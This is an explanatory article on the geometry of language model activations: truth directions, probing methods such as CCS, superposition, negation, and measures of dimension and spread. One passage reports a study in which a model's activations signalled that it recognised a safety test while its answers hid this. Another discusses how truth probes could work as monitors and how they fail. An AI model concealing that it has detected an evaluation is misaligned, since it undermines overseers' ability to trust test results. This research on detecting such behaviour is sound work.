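# The geometry of language model representations and how it changes from layer to layer

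## What a representation is in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything that precedes it. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, then rewrites that list at each layer. Researchers call such a list an *activation* or a *representation*. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers mark a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where distances and angles work the same way. Researchers can therefore ask geometrical questions about a model's representations, such as whether texts with a shared property lie along a line, and whether the arrangement at the first layer persists to the last.

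Much of the interest in these questions comes from the finding of a "truth direction". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes it as a line through the representation space along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers still dispute how widely the finding holds and whether anyone could use it to monitor a model. Following the dispute requires some vocabulary and a little geometry.

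### From text to vectors and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", the model first cuts it into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each of the five words is one token. A lookup table, the *embedding matrix*, then supplies a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. All of a model's vectors have the same number of entries, d. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, and 12,288 for GPT-3. At this stage "France" has the same vector whatever words surround it.

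The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block reads the vectors, computes new ones of the same length and adds them to what was there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update at one position as two additions:

- state after attention = previous state + attention output
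- state after the layer = state after attention + feed-forward output

Because blocks only ever add, a running sum builds up at each token position. This sum is the *residual stream*.

The attention block carries information between positions. At "is", each part of the block, called a head, computes a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector from "is" and from every earlier position, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a learned matrix and by that position's weight, and adds up the results. If a head gives "France" a weight of 0.7, most of what it writes at "is" comes from "France". A head cannot use later positions, so the activation at "The" never contains anything about France. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear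 function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to length d.

Both blocks take a normalised copy of the stream as input. LLaMA-2 divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, and older models subtract the mean first. The stream itself keeps its length, but that length does not affect a block's input, since doubling the vector leaves the normalised copy unchanged. This is one reason so much of the research concerns directions.

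After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at "is" once more and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary. This gives one score per word. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", scores of 5, 3 and 1 would become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

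A *forward pass* is one run of a text through all the layers. In a model with 32 layers, a forward pass on five tokens produces 165 activations: five embeddings, plus five more after each layer. Each activation has a *depth*, the number of layers applied so far, and a *position*, the place of its token in the text. The vectors at "is" after layers 10 and 20 differ in depth, while the vectors at "France" and "is" after layer 20 differ in position. A longer conversation adds positions but doesn't change the number of layers.

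*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions. Anything a later layer uses from earlier computation must therefore be somewhere in the residual stream, though it may be hard to find.

### Directions, projections and probes

In a model with d = 2, each activation is a vector with two entries. A *direction* is a vector of length 1, such as u = (0.8, 0.6). The *projection* of an activation onto u is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the activation (3, 1), this is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0. *Cosine similarity* divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite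 directions. The activation (3, 1) has length √10, or about 3.16, so its cosine similarity with u is 3.0 / 3.16 ≈ 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees.

| Review | Activation | Projection onto u | Cosine similarity with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Favourable | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Favourable | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Hostile | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.80 |
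| Hostile | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Hostile | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | −0.98 |

A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples without changing the model. With weights 0.8 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies five of the six reviews correctly but classifies the hostile review with activation (1, 0) as favourable.

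The usual score for such a probe is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The favourable review has the higher projection in eight of the table's nine pairs of a favourable and a hostile review, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Reversing u gives 0.11, which is still informative because the direction separates the groups in reverse order.

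AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If reviews of another genre produced the same six projections, each raised by 5, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but the probe with its old threshold would classify every review as favourable and be right half the time. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold can fail in this way even when its AUROC is high.

### How much fits into a high-dimensional space

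Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas on a plane they can form any angle. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives the typical size of their cosine similarity in d dimensions as about 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within a degree of perpendicular. A cosine similarity of 0.2 between two directions in that space would therefore be far larger than expected by chance, even though it looks negligible.

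Vectors in real language models often don't scatter evenly around zero. If they did, a typical pair in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Luisto compared all pairs of token embeddings in several models and found an average cosine similarity of 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older language model, though only 0.02 in one version of its relative RoBERTa. Whether two vectors count as similar therefore has to be judged against a baseline from the same model.

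A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Here, nearly perpendicular means a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, which Luisto translates into angles between 84 and 96 degrees. With d = 4,096, only about one random pair in six billion falls outside that range. A set of 100,000 random directions contains about five billion pairs, so there is a fair chance that every pair is nearly perpendicular, even though the set has more than twenty times as many directions as the space has dimensions. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives the general rule that the number of nearly perpendicular random vectors grows exponentially with the dimension.

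The *superposition* hypothesis holds that neural networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. A *feature* here is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. They varied how often each feature was present. When features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

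Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each neighbour and at −0.81 on the other two corners. The toy network's last step sets negative values to zero, which removes the −0.81 but not the 0.31. In 4,096 dimensions the overlaps are much smaller, but they add up. Twenty random features active at once would typically disturb the reading of another by about 0.07, and a thousand by about 0.5, half the size of a real signal. Superposition is therefore useful only if few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues called the implications of their toy networks for full-sized models "very unclear".

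Storing a feature and reading it back can also require different vectors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". To use made-up numbers, if the model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), the two vectors are far from perpendicular. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto the cat vector gives 2.6, which is too high because 0.6 of it comes from "happy". The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2, because it is perpendicular to the happy vector. The storage vectors don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other, as long as each feature's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage vectors.

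The paper's main theorem shows that reading features linearly requires extra dimensions. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active. If any decoding method is allowed, roughly k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Linear probes need a number that grows almost as k² to stay accurate even on worst-case combinations of active features. The number of possible features can still be exponential in the number of dimensions.

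### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that models represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues argue for it partly on the grounds that a layer consists mostly of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in one step. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of "represent as a direction" in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

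In the *subspace* sense, changing a concept always shifts the vector along the same line, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe can read the concept from an activation, for instance the probability that the next word will be French. In the *intervention* sense, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others. For example, it switches the output from English to French without changing a queen to a king. Researchers call such a change to a running model *steering*.

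Park and colleagues prove that the senses are linked, under definitions built on pairs of words or contexts that differ in one concept. Parallel steps between output words yield a vector that measures the concept, and parallel steps between contexts yield a vector that changes it. These two vectors generally differ, like the probe and storage vectors for "cat", and coincide only under a suitable definition of the inner product. An ordinary cosine between two concept vectors need not reflect anything about their meaning, because a model's predictions depend only on inner products between the final activation and the word vectors. If we skew all the word vectors and apply the compensating change to the activations, the predictions stay the same. But skewing can turn the perpendicular pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. Training on predictions alone gives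 no reason to prefer either version.

Park and colleagues propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular, and they found roughly that pattern in LLaMA-2. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too, as expected in 4,096 dimensions, so the pattern is weaker support for the proposal than it seems.

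In their survey, Lee and colleagues doubt the hypothesis in its usual form. The strong version, that *all* features are directions, has counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that *some* are, could hardly be false. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and set of texts it covers. The choice of feature mattered, for example, in a small model of the board game Othello. Researchers probed it for whether a square held a black or a white stone, and got 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When they probed for "my stone" or "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99 percent, because the model represented the board linearly by whose stone was on each square rather than by the stone's colour. The layer matters too. The proofs by Park and colleagues cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest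 linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

They also distinguish what a probe can decode from what the model uses. A probe may detect a property that is merely correlated with the one of interest, or one that no later layer reads. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes a similar problem in image models, where a probe can separate two classes even if no consistent direction moves an input from one to the other. A probe that measures a property well therefore may not provide a way to change it.

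A model's output may be false or may leave out something that shaped it, which matters to anyone who has to rely on the model. Some evidence suggests that activations can supply what is missing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) used a method that translates activations into words. During safety tests, the method sometimes produced "fake" and "fictional" when the model's answer gave no sign that it had detected a test. Researchers examined those cases closely, whereas a monitor would have to check for a property chosen in advance, on texts that nobody has labelled. The practical question is whether people can learn things from a model's activations that they could not have learned from its output, and reliably enough to act on them.

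## How a truth direction is found

To find a truth direction, researchers start with statements they already know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, generated most of theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false statement for each city. They sampled the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in "Poland". Otherwise, a probe could have scored well using only the country's name.

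Marks and Tegmark ran each statement through the model by itself and kept one activation, at the full stop. They chose this position after an experiment with the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved its activations, and copied them one at a time into the Chicago run. For each copy, they measured how much more likely the answer "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE". Copying had an effect at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. It also had an effect at the statement's last word and full stop, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.

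Researchers also have to choose a layer. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, compared the layers of LLaMA3-8B and chose layer 12, where true and false statements lay furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. Both teams then subtracted the average activation of each set of statements, fitted a direction to what remained, and tested it on topics they had not used in the fitting. This test is the most important step, because a direction that works only for statements about cities may reflect something about cities rather than truth.

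### Two ways to fit a direction with labels

Let x be an activation, and let y be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The two common methods are:

- difference of means: θ = (mean of x over true statements) − (mean of x over false statements)
- logistic regression: choose θ and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p = σ(θ·x + b)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A true statement with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the logistic loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30, so the method penalises confident errors heavily.

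The methods can give different directions from the same data. Suppose a model stores truth and an unrelated feature, such as whether the city is large, along the two overlapping vectors used earlier for "cat" and "happy". Truth has strength +1 or −1, and city size has strength +2 or −2. In a balanced dataset, city size averages out, so the difference of means lies exactly along the truth vector. But a true statement about a small city projects onto that vector at −0.2, so a probe that uses this direction with a threshold of zero would classify it as false. Logistic regression instead finds the direction of the earlier probe vector. City size doesn't affect the projection onto that direction, so it classifies the statement correctly.

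In this example, logistic regression is better for detecting truth, but the difference of means is the better vector to add to change truth without changing the city feature. Marks and Tegmark also used a corrected version of the difference of means, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. They proved that it matches logistic regression when both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix.

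### Searching without truth labels

Questions that nobody can answer have no labels, but a model's knowledge would be most useful on them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs only pairs of texts with opposite truth values. The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from that of each "No" text, to remove the difference that comes only from the answer word.

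A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p = σ(θ·x + b). Write p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

- consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence: (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, all from the confidence term, and one that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1, all from the consistency term. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

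CCS does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which uses the labels slightly, though they also described a way to choose without labels. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, after an adjustment that balanced the two answers, and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can find knowledge missing from the output came mainly from one model.

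Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss, though Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for the rest, has a loss of zero, just like a probe for truth. The proof does not show that such a linear probe exists in a given model, or that training would find it. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

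Farquhar and colleagues therefore added prominent distractions to see what CCS would find. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive, and appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more natural version, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They noted that the probe might have detected only whether two sentiment words in the text matched, so the result does not prove that the model represented Alice's beliefs. They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation and does not use consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

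Burns had already suggested an answer to this kind of objection in 2022. If only a few features behave like truth, people could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which removes distracting features that split the data into groups. This would help with "Banana" and "Shed", but it doesn't provide a general way to distinguish a model's knowledge from a character's opinion.

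Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explained why prominence matters. They trained CCS on a LLaMA-2 model with one term of the loss at a time. On statements about cities, accuracy was 98 percent with the confidence term and 70 percent with the consistency term. The confidence term rewards scores far from zero, so it favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term is easy to satisfy along a direction where the activations barely vary, because every probability there is close to 0.5. Schouten and Bloem proposed finding a direction along which the sum of the two activations in a pair varies little relative to the activations overall. This turns the search into a standard matrix problem with an exact solution. Their method matched the accuracy of CCS, whose results on some datasets had depended heavily on the random starting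 point.

None of this work has removed the original objection. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B political claims and asked in the prompt whether they were true. Most methods, including CCS and PCA, separated the claims by political leaning rather than truth. CCS is also no longer the most accurate unsupervised method on ordinary benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported 90.9 percent accuracy for a newer algorithm on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 63.0 percent for CCS at its best layer.

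### Transfer between topics, and changing the verdict

Marks and Tegmark tested whether directions fitted on one kind of statement work on another, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Besides cities, their datasets covered number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), Spanish translations, negated statements, pairs joined by "and" or "or", and less uniform claims from earlier studies. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with more than 95 percent accuracy, whether they were fitted by difference of means, logistic regression or CCS. The two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that each statement is true or false. Probes on the smallest model transferred less well.

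The truth probes must have used something beyond the probability of the text, because true statements are not always more probable than false ones. They usually are for statements about cities, where truth and the model's log probability have a correlation of 0.85. For negated city statements, the correlation is −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B assigns a higher probability to France than to any other country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable.

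Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affected the model's output. They showed the model two labelled examples, followed by a statement about a Spanish word and "This statement is:". For a false statement, they added the fitted vector to the activations at its last word and full stop, scaled so that it would carry the average false statement to the average true one. For a true statement, they subtracted it. They measured the effect as a fraction of the normal gap between the model's verdicts on true and false statements. Suppose that the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that adding the vector raises the false ones to 0.3. The effect is then 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model endorsed false statements as confidently as true ones. For vectors fitted on city statements and their negations,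 the results were:

| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

All three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means changed the 13-billion-parameter model's verdict far more than the other two did. We would expect this from the example of truth and city size.

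One control weakens the conclusion, because the vector that separated likely from unlikely text also changed verdicts in the 13-billion-parameter model, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54 for the difference of means, even though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark had no firm explanation, but they pointed out that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, the only ones they used in the interventions. The transfer results separate truth from plausibility better than the interventions do.

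### Why negation breaks a truth direction

Before Marks and Tegmark's study, other researchers had found that a truth classifier trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark confirmed the problem and found that adding negated statements to the training data largely cured it. Bürger and colleagues explained why. They gave each statement a truth value τ, which is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and a polarity p, which is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. They then approximated its activation as:

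activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τp t_P

The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does the same when the statement is affirmative but points the opposite way when it is negated.

The product τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have τp = +1, because both pair Paris with the country it is in. Marks and Tegmark had proposed that a model might represent such a feature, which they called "close association", alongside truth.

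To see how the two directions interact, ignore the topic average and let t_G and t_P be perpendicular, with lengths a and b. Each activation then has two coordinates, (aτ, bτp). Affirmative statements lie at τ(a, b), so a probe fitted on them points along (a, b) and gives them a score of τ(a² + b²). Negated statements lie at τ(a, −b), and the same probe gives them τ(a² − b²). Everything depends on which of the two lengths is greater:

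| a | b | Score of affirmative statements | Score of negated statements | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5τ | 3τ | Works, with a smaller gap |
| 1 | 1 | 2τ | 0 | Cannot tell true from false |
| 1 | 2 | 5τ | −3τ | Calls true statements false and false ones true |

The rule works even if the two directions are not perpendicular, because the cross terms cancel. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the polarity-sensitive part averages to zero in the difference of means. The fitted direction is then t_G alone, and it scores both kinds of statement correctly.

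The same arithmetic fits what Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite to the direction for negated statements. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. The cosine between them is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which moves from −1 through 0 towards 1 as a grows relative to b. On this reading, the model first represents whether the city and the country belong together, and only later whether the statement as a whole is true. A probe trained on affirmative statements could therefore label negated ones backwards, do no better than chance, or label them correctly, depending on the layer.

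Bürger and colleagues tested the decomposition on six topics, each with affirmative and negated statements. They fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The direction t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities, with AUROC values close to 1. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, and no third direction of comparable size when they added German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or".

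These two directions make up only a small part of the activations. The two main components accounted for about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations, and more than 60 percent of the variance left after Bürger and colleagues removed the topic averages and averaged over the statements in each group. Other parts of the activations also correlate with truth. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. High accuracy within one topic is therefore poor evidence for a general truth direction.

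Training data seems to matter more than the fitting method. When the training set included both affirmative and negated statements, logistic regression reached 94.6 percent accuracy on new topics, difference of means 92.2 and CCS 84.8. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built around t_G reached 93.9 percent, no better than logistic regression, though it did better on sentences joined by "and" or "or" and on lies in role-played conversations. The classifier includes a separate direction for polarity because affirmative and negated statements need different thresholds, even when t_G separates true from false well in both groups. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth-related space has at least two dimensions, since other kinds of statement might reveal more.

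### Why a model might represent truth at all

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, and much of the text it learns from is false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a truth direction could arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The paper calls this the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. For example, a text claiming that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

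Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened (negative). About 2.1 percent of the labelled events were negative, and two events from the same article were both negative about twice as often as expected by chance. This is indirect support at best, because an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains a negative event but no false statement.

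The main evidence comes from a toy model. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once the model has memorised the facts, it can predict the last token better by tracking whether the first pair is true. If there are many possible attributes, this lowers the loss by the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ, which is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

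A single attention layer can compute this. When it reads "France", it adds the output vector for "Paris" and subtracts the input vector for "France". When it reads "Paris", it does the opposite. The contributions cancel in a true text such as "France, Paris", but "France, Rome" leaves +Paris, −Rome, −France and +Italy. If these four vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, their sum has length 2.

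Before normalisation, true and false texts differ in length but not along any one direction, because the leftovers point in a different direction for each false pair. Normalisation, which divides each vector by its length, makes them differ along a shared direction. Suppose that every text also has a shared component of length 3, perpendicular to the leftovers. A true text then has a total length of 3, and a false one with a leftover of length 2 has a total length of √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. After normalisation, the shared component is 1.0 in the true text and 0.83 in the false one, so a single threshold on that component separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in their construction, no linear separator exists without the normalisation step. The model benefits from this step because it also makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair.

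When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. A linear separation of true from false texts emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair. A higher share of true texts delayed the separation, and when every text was true, it did not appear in the fully trained model. Small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on English sentences that the researchers had paired by truth value, went through the same two phases. Each of these models learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment does not explain why a truth direction would carry over from numbers to Spanish words.

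The pretrained model Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability when a factual statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable again. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that Llama-3-8B computes truth the way the toy model does. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

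In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. A direction that formed this way would track what most training texts claim, including their shared mistakes. The experiments on cities and Spanish words could not have distinguished such a direction from one that tracks truth, because what most texts claim about such simple matters is nearly always true.

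## Measuring the dimension and spread of representations

The truth directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found make up only a small part of a model's activations. To study the rest, researchers treat all the activations at one layer as a cloud of points and measure its shape. *Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. *Effective rank* measures how many directions carry a substantial share of the variance. *Anisotropy* is the tendency of activations to point in similar directions.

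The measured dimension and spread depend on which activations make up the point cloud. Some researchers keep one activation per text, at the last token, because only that position has access to the whole text. Others average the activations of all the tokens in each text. Both methods give one point per text, so the shape of the cloud reflects how texts differ. If the cloud instead contains the activations of every token in a single text, its shape reflects how the tokens within that text differ.

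### Intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances

A thread coiled up in a box extends in three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the thread, is enough to locate any point on it. TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used it in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* to track the intrinsic dimension of activations from layer to layer.

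Let m be the intrinsic dimension, and suppose that the points are about equally dense throughout the small region around each point. The expected number of points within distance r is then proportional to r^m. Doubling the distance takes in twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface, and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere closer than that, so the chance that it lies within some smaller distance r is (r/r₂)^m. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is greater than x when r₁ is less than r₂/x. This gives:

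- chance that μ > x: x^(−m)
- probability density of μ: m x^(−m−1)
- log-likelihood of N ratios: N ln m − (m + 1) Σ ln μ

The log-likelihood is highest where its derivative with respect to m, N/m − Σ ln μ, is zero. The estimate is therefore m = N / Σ ln μ, or one divided by the average of ln μ. An average of 1 gives one dimension and an average of 0.05 gives 20, in which case the second neighbour is typically about 5 percent farther away than the first.

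With 10,000 points, random error is about 1 percent of the estimate if the ratios are independent. Noise is a bigger problem. A real thread has some thickness, and points closer together than that thickness seem to fill three dimensions, which raises the estimate. At large distances, the curvature of the coils also distorts it. Valeriani and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate on smaller random subsets, where neighbours are farther apart, and looked for a range where it stayed stable. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses a generalised estimator called GRIDE, which compares the distances to a point's kth and 2kth nearest neighbours. The paper typically sets k at about 32, and halving or doubling k changed little.

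These checks cover only a narrow range of distances. In 20 dimensions, the 64th neighbour is only about 7 percent farther away than the 16th, and keeping a quarter of the points increases neighbour distances by the same 7 percent. An estimate can be stable over that range and still reflect noise. TwoNN also produces an estimate whether or not the points lie on a smooth surface. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, cites statistical tests which found that raw token embeddings do not lie on a smooth surface, and assumes one only from the first layer onwards.

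### Effective rank and anisotropy

Effective rank starts from the covariance matrix of the activations. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular axes, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along them. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along axis i, the two usual definitions are:

- entropy form: exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)
- participation ratio: (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², which equals 1 / Σ pᵢ²

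The participation ratio and its entropy form both equal n when n directions have the same variance and the others have none. With variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 10,000 / 9,412, or about 1.06, and the entropy form gives 1.18. Removing the first direction leaves three equal variances, so both rise to 3. A single dominant direction can therefore keep both measures near 1 even when the representations also vary along several other directions.

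Intrinsic dimension behaves differently. TwoNN depends on each point's immediate surroundings, whereas effective rank depends on the extent of the whole cloud:

| Cloud of points | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced around a circle | 1 | 2 |
| Four directions with equal variances | 4 | 4 |
| Four directions with variances 97, 1, 1 and 1 | 4 | 1.06 |
| The same cloud without its first direction | 3 | 3 |

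In the third row, the cloud is long and thin, but with a few thousand points, each point's nearest neighbours still lie in all four directions around it.

Small samples lower the measured effective rank, and this error is more severe than the random error they cause in TwoNN. A cloud spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions has a participation ratio of 4,096, but a sample of 1,000 points would give only about 800, and a sample of 10,000 about 2,900. A 100-token text can never give more than 100.

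Anisotropy is usually measured as the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Any two activations then have a cosine similarity of 9/10. Centring, which means subtracting the average activation, removes the shared vector and brings the similarity close to zero. Centring doesn't change the distances between points, so it has no effect on intrinsic dimension. It can greatly change effective rank, because without it the shared vector in this example accounts for 90 percent of the total squared length.

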